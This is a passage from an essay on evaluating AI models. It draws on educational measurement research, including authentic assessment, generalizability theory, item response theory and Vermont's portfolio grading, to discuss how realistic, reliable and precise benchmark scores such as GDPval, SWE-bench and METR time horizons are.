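Some of these features have little to do with realism. For example, a portfolio makes a score more dependable, but an employer may judge someone on a single piece of work. Frey and colleagues suggest dropping features that would improve any assessment from the definition of authentic assessment. They would keep the idea that an authentic task involves students deeply and develops or tests abilities that matter beyond the test.

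A definition from professional training is more useful for AI evaluations because it doesn't depend on how interesting the test-taker finds the task. *A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment* (Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, 2004) defines authenticity as the degree to which an assessment resembles a particular situation in working life. The assessment can resemble that situation in its task, physical setting, social setting, required product and criteria for judging that product. For example, an army mechanic who can repair a jeep in a clean garage may not be able to do it in a war zone with fewer tools.

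On this view, making a test harder or adding teamwork doesn't automatically make it more authentic, because some problems at work are simple and people solve many alone. A test can also be realistic in one respect and artificial in another.

Gulikers and colleagues asked 28 students and 11 teachers at a nursing college which of the five dimensions mattered most. The groups generally ranked the task near the top and the social setting at or near the bottom. But when the groups compared descriptions of whole assessments, most thought one with an unrealistic task was still fairly authentic. The study recorded opinions about what seems authentic and did not check whether more authentic assessments better predicted who would become a good nurse.

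### Looking realistic is not evidence

In 1991, Linn and colleagues warned against assuming that realistic tests are more valid. They sympathized with the reformers and thought testers had favored reliability at the expense of validity. But they wanted evidence that the new assessments worked, and proposed eight criteria for judging them. The right-hand column adds a counterpart for AI evaluations.

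| Criterion | Question about a school assessment | Question about an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | How does it change teaching and learning? | What will developers train for once it is popular? |
| Fairness | Do scores reflect unequal access to equipment or teaching? | Does each model get tools and instructions that suit it? |
| Transfer and generalizability | Would students do as well on other tasks? | Would the model do as well on other projects? |
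| Cognitive complexity | Do students have to reason, or can they recall the answer? | Could the model be reproducing a known solution? |
| Content quality | Do experts think the tasks are worth the time? | Would professionals accept the tasks as sound? |
| Content coverage | Which parts of the subject are missing? | Which parts of the job are missing? |
| Meaningfulness | Do students find the tasks worthwhile? | Do the tasks matter to people who would use the model? |
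| Cost and efficiency | Is the extra information worth the expense? | Is it worth paying experts to grade the work? |

Linn and colleagues gave examples of how a realistic assessment could fail. If schools had to produce good 20-minute essays, teachers might drill students in a formula that graders liked. The question about James and his college applications requires an explanation, but students could memorize a good one for that problem or a similar one. This is a problem for Wiggins's comparison with music, because a student who has rehearsed an explanation of James's mistake may still be unable to reason about percentages, while a pianist who has rehearsed a sonata can play it.

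Some reformers also hoped that performance tasks would reduce the gaps between groups of students. In the 1988 NAEP tests, black and white students' average scores differed by 0.65 to 0.70 standard deviations in reading, which was mostly multiple choice, and by 0.62 to 0.72 in writing, where students wrote essays. Adding a performance section to California's bar exam in 1984 did not narrow the gap in pass rates either. Changing the format was not enough to remove the gap in these cases, but that doesn't mean the conventional tests were fair, since both kinds of test could reflect unequal schooling.

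### The work itself or the ability behind it

Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, treats the words "authentic" and "direct" as claims about validity. Calling a test authentic implies that it leaves out nothing important about the ability, and calling it direct implies that nothing irrelevant affects the score. Messick found that every assessment falls short in both ways to some degree, so both claims need evidence.

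How much evidence people need depends on what they want to know. *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (Messick, 1994) distinguishes between assessing a performance in its own right and using it to assess knowledge, skill or some other attribute. Judges at a skating competition score the routine in front of them. A coach who watches the same routine to decide whom to train next year wants to know how able the skaters are, and one routine might be misleading.

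A company that asks an AI model to translate one contract can have a lawyer check the translation. If it is accurate, the company can use it, whether or not the model could translate another. A company that wants the model to translate all its contracts without a check must instead infer the model's ability from the translations it has seen. Both companies could use the same contract as a test, but the second would need to test many more contracts, of the various kinds it handles.

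A realistic context can also introduce irrelevant influences. Messick quotes Wiggins's observation that contextual clues make a complex situation manageable. Some of these clues belong to the real task, as when an engineer finds a fault by reading the project's records. Others exist only because of how the test was built. For example, if a tester gives a model only the three files it needs, the model doesn't have to work out which files are relevant.

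### Evaluations built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest realistic evaluations. Its 1,320 tasks, such as writing a nursing care plan or a legal brief, come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks from their own work, and a task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

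The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders rated as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including video, architecture and product design. The projects had taken them about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is out of date.

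The best scores on the two evaluations were 47.6% and 2.5%, even though both used real professional work and appeared within about a month of each other. The freelance projects were longer and more often required visual or audio work, which 2025 agents did badly. Each score applies only to its own mix of tasks, so neither measures how much human work AI could do.

The evaluations also left out parts of the jobs. GDPval's main results came from a single attempt with fairly complete instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions and left it to work out more of the context. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects that required the freelancer to talk with the client. In Gulikers and colleagues' terms, the tasks and products were realistic but the social setting was not.

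An overall preference score can hide differences in models' strengths. GDPval's graders tended to favour Claude Opus 4.1 for the appearance of its work, including slide layout, and GPT-5 for its accuracy. Layout may matter a lot in a sales presentation but hardly at all in a tax calculation. Combining appearance and accuracy in one score makes it harder to choose a model for either task.

### Would the project accept the code?

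SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests were discussed earlier, uses real bug reports but scores the repairs automatically. In a software project, maintainers normally decide which changes to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automatic scoring with maintainers' decisions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the project.

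Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents and either accepted each one or requested changes. When they requested changes, they said whether the main reason was that the repair did not do its job, broke other code, or had poor-quality code. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that had passed the automatic tests.

That figure takes account of how strict the maintainers were. The researchers mixed in human-written repairs that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports. Suppose they had approved 34% of an agent's repairs. Compared with perfect acceptance that looks poor, but compared with the human repairs it is

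$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject sound AI repairs about as often as sound human ones. If AI code looked unfamiliar and made them more suspicious, the adjusted figure would be too low.

The maintainers' standard was more realistic than the automatic tests, but the agents still worked under unrealistic conditions. They could not revise their code and resubmit it after a request for changes, as a human programmer can, so METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on their ability. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

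A benchmark that needs maintainers to review every repair is slow and expensive to repeat. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgement into the scoring. Its benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives the agent a copy of a real project and one reported problem. The scoring combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the repair works and whether it breaks anything else, as well as style and the project's conventions.

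Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. That score, on tasks chosen to be difficult, measures something different from METR's similar figure of one half, which is a share of repairs that had already passed the tests.

A rubric also includes only the criteria that maintainers thought to write down. They might reject a repair for a reason that isn't in the rubric, or accept one that broke a rule because it solved the problem better. Having maintainers occasionally review a sample of the scored repairs would show how often this happens.

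### From medical exams to patients

As a medical test gets closer to real practice, it can also test whether someone can find the relevant facts. A typical exam question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results in a paragraph, then asks for the diagnosis. The person who wrote the question has already decided which facts matter, whereas a doctor has to find them out from the patient.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft restored this step in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) by turning 304 difficult published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The AI system starts with a short summary of the case and can ask questions or order tests. A second model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it.

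If the system ordered a test that wasn't in the file, a reply of "not available" could have hinted that the test was irrelevant, so the second model made up a plausible result instead. This removed the kind of clue that worried Messick, one that exists only because the consultation is an assessment.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and challenge one another. The 2025 version, running on OpenAI's o3, diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 20% for a group of experienced generalist physicians. But the physicians were not allowed to look anything up, which doctors can do in practice.

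A later study in Science, which Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), let physicians use reference materials. On the very hard journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. Journals publish such cases partly because they are unusual, and generalists would normally refer many of them to specialists. The study therefore also used more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

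These are strong results for the ability to gather evidence and reach a diagnosis. But the patient in the simulated consultation was a reliable source of information, whereas real patients forget symptoms, leave out details that seem unimportant and misunderstand the answers they get.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot to decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek help, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or whatever they would normally use at home.

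| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at identifying the condition or choosing the level of care than people who used their normal methods. The gap between the models working alone and people using them was larger for identifying the condition, because the models alone were not especially good at choosing the level of care.

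In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

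Bean and colleagues also tried to predict these results without human participants. They tested the models on exam questions about the same kinds of condition, and had other language models play the participants. Neither method predicted how real people would do. The simulated participants were more successful than the real ones, which suggests that a simulated consultation can be too easy even when it looks like a conversation.

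The participants were pretending to be ill. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Newer models may also ask better questions and give clearer advice. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but it shows that we can't tell from a model's score alone how well people will do with its help.

The Microsoft study and the trial support different conclusions, so they do not contradict each other. A hospital that wants software to suggest diagnoses from information collected by trained staff would learn more from the Microsoft study. A health service that wants to offer a chatbot to the public needs a trial in which members of the public use the model it intends to offer.

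### What realism costs

When a model fails a realistic task, it is often hard to tell why. Suppose a project has five stages, and the model completes each one correctly 80% of the time. If one failure ruins the project and the stages are independent, the model will succeed on

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of projects. A model that is perfect at four stages but gets the fifth right only 33% of the time will have the same score. The first model needs to become more dependable throughout, while a company could use the second straight away if a person took over one stage. Testing the stages separately would distinguish the two models, but the overall score does not.

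In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the abilities behind performance, the second of Messick's two aims. They chose 18 general abilities, such as working memory, and had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability existing benchmark questions require. They then used the results of six AI systems to estimate the level at which each system begins to fail. Separately, 410 employees in six fields rated how important the same abilities were for their work.

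Combining the two estimates how well a system suits a job without requiring a realistic test for every job. But the employees rated how important each ability was compared with the others, not how much of it the work required. A system could therefore get a good suitability score and still fall short of what the job demands. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which uses to try out first.

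Realistic work is also harder to score. A program can check a multiple-choice answer instantly, but GDPval needed professionals from dozens of occupations to grade the work. Even expert reviewers can be inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had previously accepted.

The other drawback of realistic tasks is that an evaluation can include fewer of them. A multiple-choice benchmark can have thousands of questions, while the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, which took people about 7,000 hours in total. Messick describes this as a conflict between examining one complex task in depth and covering enough of the domain to generalize. The medical trial had 1,298 participants but only ten situations. Adding participants would have shown more precisely how people handle those ten situations, but not how they would handle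 others.

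## How many tasks does a dependable score need?

When American states began testing students with realistic tasks around 1990, measurement researchers worked out how many tasks a student would have to do to get a dependable score. They used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues had set out in 1972.

### Splitting a score into its causes

Suppose Ana and Ben do two science tasks, each marked out of ten.

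| | Electric circuits | Paper towels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ana does better overall, and the tasks are equally hard. But a teacher who set only the paper-towel task would think Ben was the stronger student. The ranking depends on the task, which is called an interaction between person and task.

In generalizability theory, each score is a sum of such effects:

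$$X_{pt} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_{pt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_p$ is how far person $p$ is above or below it, $\nu_t$ is how easy task $t$ is, and $\nu_{pt}$ is the interaction. Ana's 8 on circuits is $5+1+0+2$.

With enough students and tasks, researchers can estimate the variance of each part. The tester wants to detect the variance between persons, $\sigma_p^2$, because it reflects how much students would differ if they did every possible task. The other parts can cause error. Graders and occasions add more parts, since a grader may be kinder to some students than others, and a student may have a bad day.

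Some parts matter only for some decisions. If everyone does the same hard task, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. A hard task does matter if students must reach a fixed pass mark. For ranking, the generalizability coefficient with $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ graders is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{pt}^2}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma_{pr}^2}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma_{ptr,e}^2}{n_t n_r}}.$$

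The last term contains the three-way interaction and any unexplained error. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by $n_t$, and adding graders shrinks only those divided by $n_r$.

Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, illustrates this with invented data on soldiers who load and unload a revolver while observers time them. The variance between soldiers was 14.10. The soldiers' standing also changed with the occasion (9.55) and the observer (8.75), but not with the task (0), and more complicated interactions added 2.00. With one task, one observer and one occasion, the coefficient is therefore

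$$\frac{14.10}{14.10+9.55+8.75+2.00} = 0.41.$$

Having the soldiers do a hundred tasks would raise it only to 0.43, whereas having four observers time one task on two occasions would raise it to 0.65.

Researchers often aim for a reliability coefficient of at least 0.80. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, a test with that coefficient puts two randomly chosen students in the right order about 85% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.15, the order is right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

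### Five studies of practical tasks

In real studies, tasks usually caused far more error than graders did. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed three sets of data from schools and two from the military. The schoolchildren's tasks included finding out which of three paper towels held the most water. The Marine Corps riflemen's tasks ranged from measuring distances on a map to setting up a landing zone for helicopters.

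| Study | Test-takers | Variance due to person × task | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Graders added almost no error in these studies, so one well-trained grader might be enough, although graders in Vermont's portfolio programme agreed much less.

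Because the graders mattered so little, the number of tasks follows from the one-task coefficient, $g$. If $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance with one task, then $g = \sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$, and so $\sigma_\delta^2/\sigma_p^2 = (1-g)/g$. With $n$ tasks, the error variance falls to $\sigma_\delta^2/n$, and the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\delta^2/n} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g}}.$$

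Setting this equal to 0.8 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1-g}{g}.$$

For the school science study, the formula gives $4 \times 0.85/0.15 = 22.7$, which rounds to 23 tasks. It also roughly reproduces the figures for mathematics, California and the Navy. For the Marine Corps it gives 29 tasks, not the published 35. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even an unrounded coefficient of 0.115 would require only 31. The riflemen did 35 tasks in the study, so that number may have been published by mistake.

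These numbers apply to ranking people. When the aim was to compare California's students with a fixed standard, the one-task coefficient was 0.29, so a dependable score would take about ten tasks. At 15 minutes each, that is two and a half hours of testing in one subject.

Some reformers blamed testers for defining science too broadly or picking tasks that were too different. Shavelson and colleagues replied that California had designed its tasks to fit the state's science curriculum. They also found that students' rankings varied considerably even across very similar tasks, such as using batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six "mystery boxes". Making tasks even more alike might reduce the error, but the test would then cover less of the subject.

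### Long problems and short ones

Mathematics tasks that took an hour or more were no more dependable. The New Standards Project, whose partner states and districts enrolled nearly half of American public school children, tried out tasks that took one to three hours each. In *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) calculated how many of these tasks a student would need to do for a standard error of 0.25 on the project's four-point scale. That would place the student's true score within half a point either way, with 95% confidence.

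Across six pairs of tasks, each taken by 100 to 334 students, the number of tasks needed for a dependable score ranged from 9 to 17. Even nine tasks would take at least nine hours. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80, a separate goal, required from eight to more than 15 tasks with two graders. The estimates for this second goal are rough because they came from small groups of 37 to 63 students.

The project also tried hour-long sets of four short problems, which graders marked right or wrong. Four of these sets were enough for a coefficient of 0.80. A student's score on a set of short problems tended to predict their score on a long task better than their score on another long task did. This comparison involved only about 50 students in each of two groups, but it suggests that a long, realistic task is not always the best evidence of how someone will do on the next one.

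Linn and colleagues suggested saving time by giving fewer tasks to students who were clearly above or below the standard, and more to those close to it.

### The task or the day?

In most of these studies, each student did each task only once, a flaw that Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out in 1997. If Ana did badly on the paper-towel task, the researchers could not tell from the data whether she was bad at that kind of task or would have done well on another day.

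In one part of the 1993 study, 26 students did two of the science tasks in May and again in October. The interaction between person and task accounted for 32% of the variance, and the interaction between person, task and occasion accounted for 59%. Some students did well on the paper towels task in May and badly in October, while others did the reverse. The exact shares are uncertain with only 26 students and two tasks, but a follow-up paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, re-analysed the earlier data and concluded that both interactions contributed to the error.

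The number of tasks a student needs stays much the same, because doing more tasks averages out both kinds of error. But the finding undermines an easier remedy, sorting tasks into similar groups and taking a few from each. Sorting would reduce the error from differences between tasks, but a student's performance on each task would still vary from day to day.

### The margin of error in a benchmark score

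When a benchmark marks each task right or wrong, its margin of error is easy to estimate. A model with a pass rate of $p$ on $n$ independent tasks has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a 60% pass rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2 points with 500. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice as large, so a score of 60% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

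A benchmark score has some error as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. *New Report*, from the American standards institute NIST, calls that performance "generalized accuracy" and calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy". NIST analysed results from 22 models and found that some pairs could differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So a correct claim that one model beats another on a benchmark may not show that it would also win on a new set of questions.

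Scores on two tests can also vary for different reasons even when the averages are the same. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether logical arguments were valid, models were less consistent when they answered the same question again. A tester who wanted more precise scores would gain more from adding new questions to the data table set than to the logic set.

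### Run the model again or write more tasks?

Evaluators can rerun a model on the same task without it remembering the first attempt, which is impossible with a student. This lets them separately measure the two kinds of error that the school studies mixed together.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using different software and settings and running each setup ten times. A model's best and worst scores with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes a model's output the same every time.

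Some of the models were very inconsistent on individual tasks. One configuration of DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best, and the 15.5% figure to a company that needs the model to succeed every time.

Rerunning a model still does little to make a single score more precise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. They write the variance of a model's score on $N$ problems with $R$ runs each as

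$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and $\mu_w$ measures how much its results vary on the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term. On about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation to average out. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one.

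*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes even less of the variance to reruns, about 1%. But this figure counts only shifts that affect a whole run. Luck on individual answers would be part of the roughly 25% of variance that the analysis left unexplained.

Reruns are much more useful for comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answered the same questions, chance variation between runs usually caused more error in the difference between their scores than the choice of questions did. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, while the chance variation in each model's answers does not.

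In a hypothetical example, two models each score 60% on the same 500 questions. For each model, differences between questions contribute 0.18 to the variance of a single answer, and chance contributes 0.06. The models' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9.

| Standard error (percentage points) | Each question once | Each question ten times |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 | 1.9 |
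| Difference between the two models | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Asking each question ten times barely improves the estimate of either model's score but nearly halves the error in the difference between the two scores. For a two-point lead to be statistically significant, the models would have to answer about 1,500 questions once or about 460 questions ten times.

The second option needs three times as many runs, so it makes sense only when good problems are expensive. For a single model's score, Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem is the best use of a budget when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. That ratio may be realistic for evaluations built from professional work, where an expert might spend a day writing one problem, but five runs per problem would be wasteful for school arithmetic.

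### Telling the best models apart

A benchmark can rank a wide range of models reliably and still fail to separate the best few. Suppose the error that affects rankings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2+1.5^2} = 0.99.$$

If the five best models have true scores with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the coefficient for ranking them is

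$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+1.5^2} = 0.50.$$

The test is as precise as before, but there is less difference to detect. Similarly, nearly all of the 26 science students scored well, and the coefficient for ranking them was only 0.04 with one task, one grader and one occasion.

In Zhou and colleagues' ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate with 95% confidence, including the pairs among the top three. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks on which other models grade the answers. When Anand compared only ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of questions.

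Adding tasks does not always solve this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The benchmarks it analysed most closely ranked particular combinations of model and scaffold very dependably, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking the models themselves, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another.

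Adding tasks does not reduce that error. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing with 300 tasks, unlimited extra tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models only from 0.148 to 0.153. They would add no more than about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. The same thing happened in the revolver example, where a hundred tasks did almost nothing to offset disagreement between observers.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would help much more, raising the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75, because strengths peculiar to one benchmark average out. They also estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 for roughly $8,000, while running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Combining benchmarks suits someone who wants to know which model is the best general-purpose agent, but a company that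 only wants bugs fixed has little use for web-browsing tasks.

The coefficients are estimates, and a few models are not enough to estimate them well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for a combined safety score, based on five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very dependable.

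### Matching questions to ability

A question that a test-taker is almost certain to get right provides little information about its ability, and so does one it is almost certain to get wrong. Item response theory makes this precise by relating the chance of a right answer to the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, is its simplest version. A fuller version is

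$$P(X_{ij}=1) = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-z_j)}}.$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is the ability of test-taker $i$ and $z_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones, and $c_j$ is the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses the right answer. On a four-option question, $c_j$ might be about 0.25.

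In the Rasch model, the information a question provides is $P(1-P)$, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

$$SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)}}.$$

A question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information. At 95%, it provides only 0.0475. So 100 questions at 50% give as precise an estimate as 526 questions at 95%.

Adaptive testing takes advantage of this. A computer begins with a question of medium difficulty, estimates the test-taker's ability from the answer, and picks the question that would be most informative at that level. It updates the estimate after every answer and stops when the error is small enough. Large examinations have used this method, including the GRE, a test for graduate school admission.

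Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should use adaptive testing too. Running one language model through the full HELM test suite can cost $10,000, and many of the questions provide almost no information about that model. They cite researchers who accurately estimated models' scores on the whole MMLU benchmark using 100 selected questions. Those questions were the same for every model, so the result supports item response theory more directly than it supports adaptive testing.

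Choosing questions carefully can't help if the test has none that are hard enough. The research organization METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

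Only 19 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and METR notes that none would take more than 30. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't in order to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Models have improved since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

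### What item response theory assumes

The basic form of the theory assumes that a test measures one ability and that only this ability and chance determine how a test-taker does on a given question. Ana and Ben would break this assumption, because Ana is better at circuits and Ben is better at paper towels. If the assumption held, the interaction between person and task that dominated the school and military studies would have to be pure chance. Versions with several abilities relax the assumption, but they need more data.

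The theory also assumes that, for test-takers of the same ability, success on one question doesn't make success on another more likely. This assumption can fail when the questions are bugs from the same software project, and the test then seems more precise than it is.

Each question must also be equally difficult for all test-takers of the same ability. A leaked question violates this requirement because it becomes easier only for the models that trained on it. Leaks are especially damaging to an adaptive test, which may use only a few dozen questions to judge each model.

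Evaluators also cannot assume that tasks that are hard for people are hard for models. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

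Estimating difficulty from models' own answers avoids this problem, but evaluators may have only a few dozen models to try a question on, many of them closely related, while examination boards can use thousands of students. The ability scale also depends on which models are used to set it. As Zhuang and colleagues explain, a score of 1.6 typically means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those models. If evaluators set the scale again with stronger models, the same model's score will fall. To keep the scale fixed, they need to retain some of the old questions.

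Adaptive testing also makes it harder to compare two models, because they answer different questions and errors in the estimated difficulties no longer cancel out. An evaluator who wants to know which of two similar models is better may do best to give both the same questions, chosen in advance to be neither too easy nor too hard for either, and run each model several times.

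## Can graders be trusted with open-ended work?

In the science and military studies of the early 1990s, graders caused almost none of the error in people's scores. Around the same time, Vermont tried a much freer kind of assessment, and its graders disagreed so much that the state had to withhold most of the results.

Vermont was the first state to assess students statewide with portfolios, which are collections of work from the school year. In 1991–92, students in grades 4 and 8 kept one portfolio for writing and another for mathematics. Graders scored the student's best piece of writing and the rest of the writing portfolio separately, on five criteria such as organization and voice. In mathematics, they scored five to seven of the student's best pieces on seven criteria. They used a four-point scale for each criterion. State officials hoped to avoid the distortions that test pressure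 had caused elsewhere, and wanted to leave teachers free to choose their own tasks.

*The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) measured how similarly two graders ranked the same students' work, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average for a single criterion was between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on the subject and grade. On Vermont's standardized writing test, where every student answered the same prompt, it was 0.75 in grade 4 and 0.67 in grade 8. Two graders gave a student's best piece of writing the same score just under half the time.

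Teachers graded their own students' writing, and volunteers then regraded a sample. In grade 4, both groups gave the best pieces an average of 2.8, so favouritism was not the problem.

Random grading errors largely cancel out over a whole state, so Vermont could still publish statewide averages. But ASCD's *The Promise of Portfolios* (1993) reports that the state could not release the scores it had planned to publish for groups of school districts. Koretz and colleagues also advised against publishing the share of students at each score, because grading errors push too many students towards the extremes. For example, 17% of fourth-graders scored 2 for understanding the mathematics task, but they estimated that the true share was about 8%.

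### Why Vermont's graders disagreed

In the studies with little grader error, all the students did the same tasks. Graders could practise on samples of the exact task they would grade, and a narrow rubric could list what to look for. In the paper-towel experiment, for instance, a grader might check whether the student wet all three towels equally.

Vermont's graders had less specific guidance. In one sample of three schools, 57 mathematics portfolios contained about 80 different tasks, and only two appeared in more than one school. The writing criteria had to fit poems, letters and essays. Mathematics graders had to keep 28 score descriptions in mind, four for each of the seven criteria.

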